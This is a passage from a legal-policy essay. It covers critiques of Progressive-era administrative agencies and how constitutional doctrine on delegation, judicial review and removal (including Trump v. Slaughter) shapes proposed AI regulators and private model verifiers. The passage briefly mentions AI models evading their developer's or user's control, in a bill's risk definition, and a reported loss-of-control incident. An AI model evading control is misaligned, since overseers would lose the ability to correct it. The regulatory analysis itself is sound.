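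Pestritto supports the second step by explaining that the Progressives wanted government by experts to manage a modern economy, and that natural rights and the separation of powers stood in the way. Following the German philosopher Hegel, they believed that good pay and a secure post would free officials from self-interest. They therefore saw less need for three older safeguards: that Congress may not hand over its lawmaking power, that the same people may not make a rule, enforce it and judge those accused of breaking it, and that administrators answer to an elected president. Pestritto's most damaging quotation is from Wilson's notes of 1891, where Wilson wrote that administration "must be given leave, or take it, to proceed without specific warrant".

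Those words would let officials act on matters the law does not address, which is dangerous but different from letting them do what the law forbids. Pestritto also quotes Goodnow's statement that the legislature should determine rights. This is hard to reconcile with Pestritto's claim that Goodnow wanted expertise to replace the consent of the governed, because a legislature that narrows a right has at least been elected.

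The political theorist John Marini makes a more philosophical case in *Unmasking the Administrative State*. According to Thomas's review for the Federalist Society, Marini holds that the original American theory of limited government relied on prudence, not science, and that the Progressives denied that any moral truth outlasts its own period. This alarms Marini, Thomas explains, because if rights depend on historical development, people whom it seems to disfavour have no higher standard to appeal to. Many Progressives did use Darwinian ideas to justify denying Black Americans equal rights. Marini is much less persuasive about later events. He argues that the bureaucracy brought down President Nixon over Watergate but never specifies how, and Thomas notes that his chapter on the affair leaves out the White House recordings and the congressional investigations.

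William Novak agrees with much of Marini's description of the Progressives but, unlike Marini, thinks their break with limited government was an achievement. If Novak is right about the local roots of regulation, the break was also smaller than Marini supposes, because towns had already spent much of the nineteenth century enforcing fire rules, banning liquor and controlling disease. But his evidence that the public wanted regulation does not show that regulators respected anyone's rights, since large majorities of white voters also wanted segregation.

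Daniel Ernst denies the second step more directly. In *Tocqueville's Nightmare* (2014) he argues that lawyers and judges did much to shape the agencies between 1900 and 1940, and made commissions notify the parties, hear them and justify decisions by the evidence, much as a court would. One of them was Charles Evans Hughes, who set up utility commissions as governor of New York and later reviewed agencies' decisions as Chief Justice. The Progressives' theory clearly influenced how professors justified agencies, but Ernst gives good reason to doubt that it determined how agencies had to treat the people whose cases they decided.

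### Vaccination, quarantine and sterilisation

Public health is a better test of the third step than anything the Progressives wrote about themselves, because it shows what boards of specialists did when they believed society badly needed something.

In 1902, during a smallpox outbreak, the board of health in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordered residents to be vaccinated. State law let local boards do this when they thought it necessary. Henning Jacobson, a pastor who said that a childhood vaccination had made him ill, refused and was fined $5. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the Supreme Court upheld the fine seven to two. Justice John Marshall Harlan, writing for the majority, thought it reasonable for the legislature to leave the decision to a board whose members were presumably qualified, and he thought judges should not choose between medical theories.

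But Harlan limited the power of such boards. He wrote that courts could intervene if a board acted arbitrarily or went far beyond what public safety reasonably required. They could also protect an adult whose health would make vaccination cruel. The law punished people for refusing but did not have them vaccinated by force. Goodnow cited rulings on compulsory vaccination as evidence that the police power was free of constitutional limits, but the opinion in *Jacobson* contradicts that claim.

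A federal court had already enforced such a limit in San Francisco. In May 1900, after cases of bubonic plague, the city's health authorities barred Chinese residents from leaving unless they accepted a new and risky inoculation. The court blocked the order because officials had singled out one race without evidence that its members were more likely to carry the disease. A few weeks later, it ended a quarantine of Chinatown whose boundary left out buildings that white people occupied. The health officials acted as the third step predicts, but the court stopped them, so the fourth step does not follow.

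As governor of New Jersey in 1911, Wilson signed a law that let the state sterilise people in its institutions whom it considered feeble-minded or epileptic. Under the law, an expert board made up of a surgeon, a neurologist and the state's commissioner of charities chose Alice Smith, a woman with epilepsy, for the operation. In 1913 the New Jersey Supreme Court, a court of the kind Wilson had called essential, stopped it, ruling that the state could not single out people who happened to live in institutions.

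Between 1913 and 1921 courts also blocked sterilisation laws in at least five other states. Some judges objected to unequal treatment, some to cruel punishment and some to the lack of a fair hearing. Supporters of sterilisation learned from these defeats, and Virginia's 1924 law provided for notice, a guardian, a hearing before the institution's board and appeals to the courts.

The institution chose Carrie Buck, an 18-year-old whose foster parents had her committed after she became pregnant. She said a relative of theirs had raped her. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927) the Supreme Court approved her sterilisation by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the procedure had been careful, and that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was broad enough to cover sterilisation. He cited *Jacobson*, which had upheld a small fine during an epidemic, but ignored its limits in approving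 irreversible surgery based on a theory about heredity.

The theory was wrong, and the hearing was close to a sham. The legal historian Paul Lombardo, in *Three Generations, No Imbeciles* (2008), showed that Buck's lawyer had served on the institution's board and supported sterilisation. The lawyer called no witnesses for her. The state's case depended partly on a social worker's impression that Buck's baby daughter was not quite normal, and the girl later made her school's honour roll. Virginia sterilised some 8,000 people under the law before repealing it in 1974.

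*Buck* is the critics' best case. Specialists believed that society needed the operations, and no legal limit stopped them. The case also shows how weak a right to procedure alone can be, since the state followed every required step and still sterilised Buck. A rule that the state may never sterilise anyone against her will would have protected her, and applying it would have required no expertise.

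The Progressives' theory of rights is harder to blame for the result, because two of the justices who joined Holmes, George Sutherland and James McReynolds, firmly believed in constitutional limits on government. Sutherland had written the 1923 opinion that struck down a minimum wage for women. The only dissenter, Pierce Butler, gave no reasons.

Louis Brandeis, the Progressive on the Court whom critics would most expect to treat limits as provisional, also joined *Buck*. He had advised Wilson on creating an expert agency, the Federal Trade Commission. Yet two weeks after *Buck* he wrote one of the most famous defences of free speech in American law, in *Whitney v. California*. In 1922 he had written for a unanimous Court that a judge must decide whether a person facing deportation is a citizen. An agency could not waive that rule by pointing to its experience, and Landis later declined to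 criticise the rule.

Brandeis's dissent in *Olmstead v. United States* (1928) shows that belief in a changing constitution can tighten limits on government as well as loosen them. Federal agents had tapped telephones without a warrant. The majority held that this was not a search because the agents had not entered anyone's house. Brandeis replied that the Court had let governments adapt to modern conditions, citing *Buck* as an example, and that the clauses protecting individuals must therefore adapt too. He argued that the ban on unreasonable searches should cover telephone calls. He also warned that people should guard their liberty most carefully when the government means well, though he seems not to have noticed that this warning applied to *Buck*.

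### Other guardians in the same years

Courts, legislatures and markets did not reliably protect rights either, so expert boards deserve less of the blame than they otherwise would.

The courts defended property and contracts most consistently. Two months after *Jacobson*, the Supreme Court struck down New York's 60-hour weekly limit for bakers. Fixed property rights sometimes protected unpopular people, which supports the critics' case. In 1917 the Court struck down a Louisville ordinance that barred Black people from moving into homes on mostly white blocks, because it interfered with an owner's right to sell. But in 1903 the Court refused to help Black citizens whom Alabama had kept off the voting rolls, and in 1919 it unanimously upheld a ten-year prison sentence for Eugene Debs, the Socialist leader, over a speech against the war.

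Debs was in prison because elected legislators had passed the Espionage Act. Elected legislators also passed Virginia's sterilisation law, and in the same session they tightened the state's ban on interracial marriage. They had deliberately given the board the power it used to choose Carrie Buck for sterilisation.

Private agreements did not protect people either. After the Louisville decision, white homeowners increasingly wrote racial bans into their deeds, and in 1926 the Supreme Court declined to interfere. Many employers made workers promise not to join a union. When Congress and Kansas tried to stop this, the Court ruled for the employers in 1908 and 1915, citing freedom of contract.

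This does not excuse the sterilisation boards, but it means that abolishing them would have given the decision to somebody else with a poor record. People usually escaped sterilisation because one institution could stop another, as the New Jersey court stopped the board that Wilson had approved.

### What an institution's origins can settle

Even if the Progressives had designed every agency on Goodnow's view of rights, the agencies could have changed since. The English jury grew partly out of inquests in which Norman kings made neighbours answer questions under oath, often to find out what people owed the Crown, but it later became a protection against the Crown. Institutions can also lose good qualities. Thomas draws on the historian Alan Brinkley's account of how Thurman Arnold ran the federal antitrust office under Franklin Roosevelt. Farmers, workers and small merchants had campaigned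 for decades to take power away from large companies, but Arnold cared mainly about consumer prices and treated the efforts of labour unions much as he treated monopolies. Since the antitrust office moved away from the popular aims behind it, an agency's Progressive origin cannot prove that it is still hostile to rights.

John Rohr, a scholar of public administration, relied on this possibility. In *To Run a Constitution* (1986), he agreed with critics that Wilson and Goodnow had strayed from the founders' principles, so he largely accepted the first step, but he argued that the administrative state itself can be consistent with the Constitution. Civil servants swear an oath to uphold it, and in earlier work he had wanted them to study Supreme Court opinions to learn the values they were promising to protect. This is a sensible way to train officials, although the lawyers who later reinterpreted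 the ban on torture had also sworn an oath.

Blake Emerson defends the Progressives. In *The Public's Law* (2019), he accepts that they learned from Hegel that freedom depends on social institutions, but says the more democratic Progressives wanted agencies to deliberate with the people their decisions affect, and thought the state owed citizens the conditions they need to govern themselves. An agency that held this view would have a reason to protect some rights even when they were inconvenient. That answers the third step in principle, but it offers less protection to someone like Carrie Buck, whom officials had already judged unfit to take part.

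In *Law and Leviathan* (2020), the legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argue that American administrative law already contains moral principles, such as that agencies should follow their own rules and avoid punishing people retroactively. The managers in the SEC case would have welcomed the second principle. But in *Common Good Constitutionalism* (2022), Vermeule rejects the idea that individual rights override the common good. He draws on a classical tradition of natural law that goes back to Rome, which is nearly the reverse of Goodnow's belief that rights evolve. Vermeule therefore comes close to the critics' conclusion but rejects their first premise as a basis for it. His example suggests that whether permanent moral truths will restrain the state, as Marini hopes, depends on which truths officials believe in and who enforces them.

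None of these replies answers Philip Hamburger's objection that administrative law revives the lawless power of kings, because his objection doesn't depend on what the Progressives believed. In a Columbia Law School interview, *Professor Philip Hamburger’s Indictment of the Administrative State* (2017), he considers the reply that Congress authorises agencies and judges review them. He answers that legislation also authorised much of the absolute power of European kings, and that courts reviewed much of it. He adds that American courts often defer to agencies on both the law and the facts. If he is right, an agency would be unlawful even if it respected free speech and privacy, so his objection is to the agency's existence rather than its ability to keep to limits.

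### The charge against AI regulators

Critics can oppose an expert AI agency without mentioning Goodnow or Wilson. Reason Foundation's *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI* attacks a proposal by Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel for a global agency that would, among other tasks, convene experts on misinformation and ask how governments might penalise its spread. The essay warns that any ruler who wanted to silence a critic could cite the agency as a neutral authority on what is false. It argues more generally that experts with power will eventually abuse it, because "Experts are people." Dickinson's objection to AI agencies, which draws on Hayek, and Law & Liberty's complaint about official discretion do not rely on the Progressives either.

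These arguments are stronger because they leave out the history. Human weakness is a reason to limit any official, whatever that official's theory of rights. The Reason Foundation essay also concedes that the international nuclear and aviation agencies have finite, familiar and measurable goals. Its objection is therefore weaker against a body that only tests whether frontier models can help people build weapons or break into computers.

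J. Kennerly Davis, a lawyer who blames the Progressives, proposes a remedy that the fourth step of their critics' argument would rule out. In a book review that the James Wilson Institute excerpts, he says that experts lack both the knowledge and the legitimacy to direct the economy. He wants regulators to start from respect for natural rights and to disturb private arrangements only when a statute clearly authorises it, but he does not ask for regulation to end. His remedy makes sense only if regulators can keep to a limit.

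Some AI proposals already contain limits, such as the harm threshold and the federal judge in Anthropic's draft bill, or the due process that Jacobs and her colleagues promise. These control when and how a regulator may act, whereas fixed limits would list things the regulator may never do, however dangerous the model.

Congress wrote such a clause for another new technology in February 1927, ten weeks before *Buck*. The Radio Act created a Federal Radio Commission to license broadcasters and denied it any power of censorship. In 1930 the commission refused to renew the licence of a Kansas station whose owner prescribed medicines on the air to listeners he had never examined. It later did the same to the station of a Los Angeles minister who had used it to attack Catholics, Jews and city officials. A federal appeals court upheld both decisions, reasoning that censorship meant checking broadcasts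 in advance and that the commission had only considered what the stations had already broadcast.

The commission accepted the limit but read it narrowly, and judges allowed this. If a law banned "censorship" by an AI regulator, that ban could be read just as narrowly. A better clause would forbid the regulator to refuse or revoke a licence because of opinions expressed by a developer or in its model's output, before or after release. It would also let the developer ask a judge to decide the question afresh.

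## Delegation and independence in American law

A clause that forbids a regulator from punishing opinions protects people directly. The American Constitution also protects them indirectly, by restricting how much power Congress can give an agency, letting courts review the agency's work and controlling who can dismiss its heads. These limits apply even when the agency's experts are right about a danger. In June 2026 the Supreme Court changed the rules on dismissal, so an independent AI commission can no longer work as its supporters intended.

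### How much Congress may hand over

Article I of the Constitution gives Congress all federal legislative power, but since 1928 the Supreme Court has let Congress delegate decisions to officials if the statute gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Court has struck down statutes for lack of such a principle only twice, both times in 1935. It has approved instructions as loose as a direction to license broadcasters in the "public interest".

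A serious challenge to this tolerance failed in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Congress had ordered the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect money from telecommunications companies and subsidise service for poor and rural customers, but it had set neither a rate nor a cap. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for six justices, held that Congress must make clear both the general policy and the boundaries of the power it delegates. She found those boundaries in a requirement that the money be "sufficient" for the programme, which barred the FCC from collecting more or less than the programme needed. Justice Neil Gorsuch and two colleagues dissented.

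By that standard, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is quite specific. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give help with a weapon that is not publicly available, commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control. An official who tried to use the Act against job losses or misinformation would exceed these limits.

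Another definition leaves much more open. Assessors would check whether a developer's safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Under this definition, no number of deaths is too many if the benefits are large enough. A court would probably accept the instruction because it identifies what to compare. The intelligible-principle test requires only that Congress give some guidance, so Congress can still delegate the choice about values.

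Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims an extraordinary power must point to clear authorisation from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Court used the doctrine to stop the environmental regulator from making power companies shift away from coal. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) six justices held that a 1977 law allowing the President to "regulate" imports in an emergency did not let him impose tariffs. Three of the six relied on the doctrine, while the other three thought an ordinary reading of the law was enough.

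A president who tried to license AI models under an old emergency statute would therefore probably lose in court. The FRONTIER Act avoids most of this problem by naming the powers it grants, but the doctrine would still keep officials from adding to them. For example, the Act's new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the requirements for safety frameworks. If the Under Secretary made every developer promise not to train a model without government permission, that would turn a planning rule into a licensing system. A court would probably strike the requirement down because Congress did not clearly authorise licensing.

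The bill applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The Under Secretary may raise these thresholds by regulation but may not lower them. This delegation is easy to defend in court because the official can only release companies from duties, but it is much harder to defend as safety policy. Suppose better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year. In two years, a model as dangerous as today's 10^26 model would need only 2.5 × 10^25 operations, and only Congress could extend the law to cover it.

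The Under Secretary could also raise a threshold too far. The bill requires each threshold to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, so a level that exempted everybody would defeat its purpose. In a similar case in 1994, the Supreme Court held that the FCC could not use its power to "modify" a price-filing requirement to abolish it for nearly every long-distance company. But somebody would have to sue, and a lax rule is harder to challenge in court than a strict one. A developer can nearly always challenge a rule it must obey, whereas a member of the public needs a concrete injury, and a small chance of a disaster that would affect everyone is hard to present as one.

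### How courts check an agency's work

Every regulation under the FRONTIER Act would have to follow the notice-and-comment procedure of the 1946 Administrative Procedure Act. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the framework requirements and the rules for private verifiers. That is a short time for an agency that must read the comments and answer the important ones, and a court can set aside a rule that ignores a serious objection.

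The agency must also give adequate reasons. In 1981 the federal road-safety agency cancelled a rule that required cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts. It reasoned that manufacturers would mostly install belts that drivers could easily detach. Two years later, the Supreme Court ruled the cancellation arbitrary because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. The judges could see that the objection to detachable belts did not apply to airbags without knowing how many lives airbags would save. A court could review an AI rule in the same way, without understanding how a model works.

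Judges now decide for themselves what statutes mean. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled a 1984 precedent that required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The case began when herring fishers objected to paying for observers that a federal agency required on their boats. Landis's view that judges should defer to agencies on some questions of law has now largely been rejected.

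*Loper Bright* leaves agencies some discretion where Congress expressly grants it. The FRONTIER Act, for example, lets the Under Secretary set criteria for when a change to a model is a "substantial modification", so a court would mainly check that the criteria are reasonable and within the authority Congress granted. The bill gives no similar power to define "catastrophic risk", so a judge would decide what "material" means, whether a series of linked attacks is a "single incident", and when public information is "substantially similar" to a model's output. The bill requires developers to report a "loss of control" of a model but does not define the phrase, so a court might also have to decide whether it covers incidents like the one at OpenAI.

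Courts still defer to specialists on technical facts. In 1983 the Supreme Court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission license reactors on the assumption that permanently buried waste would release no significant radiation. It said that judges should defer most when an agency makes predictions in its own field "at the frontiers of science", a description that fits frontier AI well.

Suppose testers estimate that a model adds one chance in 10,000 a year of an attack that kills 50 people. A court would probably accept the estimate if the tests were sound, but it would decide without deference whether one in 10,000 is "material". The Supreme Court faced a similar problem in 1980, when it struck down a strict limit on benzene in workplaces because officials had not first found a significant risk. Four justices wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water could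 not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant. One in 10,000 lies between these examples, so this bill, like Anthropic's, leaves a judge to decide how likely a disaster must be. Congress could settle the matter by putting a probability in the definition.

### Why agencies had independent heads

Supporters of independence think some decisions should not change whenever the White House wants a different answer. Long terms let commissioners learn a field, and companies can plan when rules do not depend on political favour. Protection from dismissal also makes it harder for a president to use an agency against enemies or to help friends. These reasons apply strongly to AI, where a president may want to dismiss an official who reports that the country's best model is unsafe.

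The Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), although the statute allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Humphrey died, and his estate sued for his pay. The Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. In 1926 it had held that a president could fire a postmaster at will, but it reasoned that FTC members did not exercise executive power because their work was partly legislative and partly judicial. On the same day, the Court struck down one of the New Deal's broadest delegations.

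President Trump broke with this precedent in March 2025 by firing the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the trial court. On 29 June 2026, six Supreme Court justices ruled for the President in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's*.

Chief Justice John Roberts began with the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to a single President. He reasoned that one person cannot carry out the laws alone and cannot answer for subordinates he cannot dismiss. He relied on debates in the first Congress, which in 1789 recognised a presidential power to remove department heads. He held that the FTC's work of writing binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing for penalties is all executive. He doubted that *Humphrey's* had ever delivered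 "a promised land of technocratic governance", because officials the President cannot fire often become more obedient to Congress.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, replied that the Constitution does not mention removal, and that Congress and more than a dozen presidents had built agencies in reliance on *Humphrey's*. She warned that the other safeguards depend on tenure. Without it, a president can empty the seats that a law reserves for the opposing party. When she wrote, the FTC had two commissioners left, both Republicans.

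The majority treated presidential control as a fixed limit on Congress, without asking whether expert independence does enough good to justify some loss of that control. Yet on the same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court recognised an exception. Five justices refused to let Trump remove Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, while her lawsuit continued. Trump had accused her of making false statements in mortgage documents. The Court held that the law entitled Cook to an explanation of the evidence and a chance to respond, and that Congress may protect the Reserve's governors because presidents did not control the first national banks, chartered in 1791 and 1816.

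An AI commission has no eighteenth-century predecessor, so it could hardly claim this exception. Sotomayor asked why the founders' fear of political interference should count for monetary policy but not for other fields. The majority can answer that relying on history keeps the exceptions few, while allowing one wherever there is a good reason would keep adding to them. But its approach makes a regulator's independence depend on whether the founders had a similar institution, which is a strange test for a technology they could not have imagined.

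Gorsuch joined the majority in *Slaughter* but wrote separately about the decision's consequences. Agencies still have large powers to make rules and decide cases, and a president can now coordinate them. A company that survives an investigation by one agency may face a new rule from a second and a prosecution from a third. Congress can delegate such power with a simple majority, but it may need two-thirds of both houses to take it back if the president vetoes the repeal. Gorsuch therefore wants the Court to enforce the limits on delegation more strictly. Justice Brett Kavanaugh had taken nearly the opposite view in *Consumers' Research*, where delegations to independent agencies troubled him more than delegations to officials a president controls. If Gorsuch's view prevails, a provision as open-ended as the balancing clause in the FRONTIER Act will be harder to defend.

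### What Congress can still build

*Slaughter* barely affects the FRONTIER Act and Ted Lieu's bill, because both give their main powers to departments whose heads a president could already dismiss. It mainly weakens independent commissions like the one ControlAI proposes. Such a commission could keep its staggered terms and party balance on paper, but the President could fire any member who opposed him. The Securities and Exchange Commission, on which ControlAI modeled its proposal, never had a formal rule against dismissal, though presidents and courts had assumed it did.

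Testing the ruling could also leave Congress worse off. When a court finds a ban on dismissal unconstitutional, it usually strikes out the ban and keeps the rest of the law. If Congress gave the power to license models to an AI commission whose members were protected from dismissal, the president would probably end up controlling the licences. Congress could prevent this by providing that the licensing power lapses if a court removes the protection.

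Congress might still be able to protect the heads of an agency from being fired by the President if the agency only gathers and reports facts. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent bodies to assist with its own work, and he distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature". A testing institute that reported to Congress, without making rules or punishing anyone, would have a reasonable claim to this protection, though its power to demand access to a company's models might still count as executive. The President could then refuse to act on the institute's reports but could not fire its heads, which fits the argument that specialists should measure a risk and elected politicians should decide how much of it to accept.

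The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes tools Congress has besides removal protections. Congress can set a quorum, the number of members who must be present before a commission acts. It can require more than a simple majority, prescribe procedures and give the Senate a vote on appointments. It can also take powers away from an agency or divide them among several.

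Such rules could, for example, require four votes for a licence decision on a commission with three members from the President's party and two from the other. The President's party would then have to persuade at least one opponent. The President can fire both members from the other party, but the remaining three cannot act. He therefore cannot use the commission against a rival company, but he can still stop it from working. A paralysed commission would block every new release if the law requires a licence for each model, but none if developers may release models unless the commission objects. Congress should choose between these defaults when it writes the law, because a paralysis can last. The board that hears federal employees' appeals lacked a quorum from January 2017 to March 2022, and about 3,800 cases piled up.

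The FRONTIER Act unnecessarily gives up one of these tools, Senate confirmation. The Secretary of Commerce alone would appoint the Under Secretary, who writes the rules and licenses the verifiers. A small amendment could require the Senate's consent. Whether Congress can protect the technical staff from dismissal is less certain. The Congressional Research Service notes that *Slaughter* left open whether Congress can still protect lower-ranking officers, and that the ruling may affect the civil service too. Analysts who fear dismissal might soften their reports, which would damage the agency before its head made any decision.

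States can still create independent regulators, because the clause that *Slaughter* interprets concerns only the federal executive. California's governor appoints the members of its utilities commission for six-year terms, but only the legislature can remove them, by a two-thirds vote of each house and for causes such as incompetence. The original FRONTIER Act would greatly limit this option for frontier AI. It would preempt any state requirement that developers obtain certification or approval to develop or release a model, if the requirement relates to catastrophic risk.

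The same bill would let state attorneys general receive incident reports and assessments if they choose, and sue developers for penalties of up to $1 million a day. Voters elect most of them, and no president can fire them. But while a suit by the US Attorney General against a developer is pending, the states may not begin or continue their own cases over the same violations. An administration friendly to the developer could therefore sue first, proceed slowly and settle for a small penalty.

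### The nuclear comparison

People who want a strong AI regulator often cite the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Its five members serve staggered five-year terms, no more than three may belong to one party, and its statute allows dismissal only for cause. Sotomayor listed the commission among the agencies that *Slaughter* would probably transform.

Trump had begun to tighten his control over the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before the ruling in *Slaughter*. In May 2025 he ordered it to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider how it sets radiation limits. In June he fired a Democratic commissioner, Christopher Hanson, without giving a legal cause. This supports the view that *Slaughter* changes little in practice. Presidents already chose the chairs of most commissions and filled vacancies with allies. The head of the FDA has never had protection from dismissal,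 yet the agency built a strong reputation for expertise. In 2013 the legal scholars Kirti Datla and Richard Revesz argued that agencies do not divide neatly into independent and executive ones, because each has its own mixture of terms of office, rules on party balance, budgets and legal powers.

They are right about most technical work. An engineer checking a cooling system uses the same equations whoever can fire the commissioners, and a reactor owner must still meet the legal safety standard. Protection from removal matters most in the rare case when experts disagree with the President about something he cares about. An AI regulator would face such a case if it wanted to hold back the leading product of a company close to the White House. A commissioner could still vote against the release but could expect to be fired.

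The Atomic Energy Commission, created in 1946, came to both promote and regulate civilian nuclear reactors. Critics thought promotion weakened its attention to safety, and in 1974 Congress gave the two jobs to separate agencies. The Commerce Department, which would run the FRONTIER Act, also has the job of helping American companies sell their products. *Slaughter* does not stop Congress from moving AI safety to an agency whose staff have no duty to promote the industry.

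### Private verifiers as a substitute

Licensed private verifiers might provide some of the independence that commissions have lost, because a president cannot dismiss a private firm's employees. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed such a system for AI, called "regulatory markets", in 2019, before *Slaughter*. The government would set a required result, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators that could achieve it. Each AI company would have to hire one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would revoke the licence of any whose clients missed the target.

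The plan works best when failures are frequent enough to count. After a million journeys, officials can tell a good regulator of self-driving cars from a bad one. A verifier of frontier models may do careless work for ten years without a catastrophe, or excellent work and see one in the first year. Customers would then favor verifiers with low prices and a pleasant manner, because they could observe those qualities.

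California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, applied the idea through liability law. Under the original bill, the state's attorney general would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. Certification would be voluntary, and developers that obtained it would gain protection against claims for personal injury or property damage. This protection would give developers a reason to accept supervision, but it would also weaken victims' claims when a certifier had been too lenient.

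The FRONTIER Act would instead make verification compulsory for the largest developers. To get a licence, a verifier would submit its testing methods to the Under Secretary, who would have to find that the methods were adequate and that the verifier was independent of the AI industry. The verifier would then assess its client at least every six months, covering models in internal use as well as released ones. Its report would go to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit it first. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier another seven to judge whether that response was good enough. If new evidence overturned an earlier finding, the verifier would have to report this within seven days.

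A verifier could not block a release itself. It would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce, who could issue a stop order. Otherwise it could only recommend improvements. The bill penalises a developer that withholds access or fails to respond, but sets no explicit penalty for one that responds on time and rejects the recommendations.

This arrangement would give verifiers more protection from politics than commissioners have under *Slaughter*. The Under Secretary could revoke a licence only after making one of the findings in the bill, such as that the verifier's methods were obsolete, and a court could review the reasons. A commissioner can be dismissed with a one-line letter. But verifiers could still feel some political pressure, because they would know that the official who controls their licences answers to the President's appointee.

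### When the assessed firm pays

The greater threat to verifiers' independence may come from their clients. The FRONTIER Act requires a developer to "retain" a licensed verifier, so the developer chooses its own examiner and presumably pays it. Before 2008, banks likewise paid credit-rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities and could switch to a competitor. The agencies gave top ratings to many securities that soon collapsed.

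A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, measured the effect more directly. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The researchers worked with the state regulator on 473 factories. For about half of them, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely than those hired by the other factories to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited then reduced their pollution.

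The FRONTIER Act includes part of this remedy. The Under Secretary would write rules on conflicts of interest and could order a new assessment to check an earlier one, but the bill does not require random assignment or a central fund. Both would be worth adding because the market would be tiny. If there are only about five very large developers, a verifier with two clients could lose half its income by offending one of them. A ban on paying for a particular result would not solve this problem, since the client could hire another verifier next time.

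The threat of lawsuits would give verifiers little reason to resist. The bill makes them immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed, except for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could not recover it from the verifier. Supporters could reply that nobody would enter this market while facing unlimited damages, but that is a better argument for capping damages than for near-complete immunity.

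The risk of losing a licence, by contrast, encourages verifiers to report too much. A verifier whose client's model proves unsafe would keep its licence only if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the client failed to carry out. The simplest defence is to list every imaginable weakness. Officials could then receive reports that mention the real danger among hundreds of minor ones.

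### Delegating to companies and to AI systems

Giving private parties the power to regulate raises a separate constitutional doubt. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set binding wages and hours for their competitors. In 1940 it approved a revised system in which industry boards proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The difference was that public officials kept the final decision. The Court relied on that distinction in *Consumers' Research* to approve a private company's role in the telephone fund, because the company gave advice and the FCC decided. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed with the result but doubted that there is a separate rule against private delegation.

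The FRONTIER Act's verifiers seem to be on the safe side of this line as long as their recommendations remain advice. Their legal position would be more doubtful if a regulation made their findings binding, because the bill gives developers no appeal to the Under Secretary against a verifier's judgement. In 2024 one appeals court held that a private horse-racing authority could draft rules for the FTC's approval but could not enforce them. Two others disagreed about enforcement, and in 2025 the Supreme Court sent the cases back to be reconsidered. A right of appeal to an official would make the AI scheme easier to defend in court and fairer to developers.

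The same principles help when the delegate is an AI system. Verifiers who face as many test records as Anthropic searched for break-ins will probably use AI to read them. In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), the legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued that agencies can use machine learning within existing law, partly because people must give an algorithm a precise goal. This works for counting break-ins but works badly for deciding whether a model's benefits outweigh its risk of mass death, because somebody must first put a number on the value judgement. A programmer could end up making a choice that Congress left open.

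American agencies may take facts and advice from outsiders, but they generally may not hand outsiders the final decision without permission from Congress. If the same rule applied to AI, a verifier could use a model to find suspicious records, provided that a person checks them and decides what they mean. A score with no explanation would also fail the requirement to give adequate reasons. The FRONTIER Act keeps responsibility with people by requiring a senior member of the verifier's staff to sign each report and certify its accuracy. A rule against grading a developer's model with another model from the same developer would be a sensible addition, since both might miss the same faults.

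### Whether constitutional rights bind a verifier

The Constitution mostly restrains governments, so a private company can usually do things that would violate rights if an official did them. A licence does not by itself turn a company into part of the state. In 1982 the Supreme Court held that nursing homes were not acting for the state when they moved patients to cheaper care, although the state paid most of the bills and regulated the homes closely. The transfers rested on private doctors' medical judgement. A verifier could similarly argue that its opinion of a developer's safeguards is a private professional judgement.

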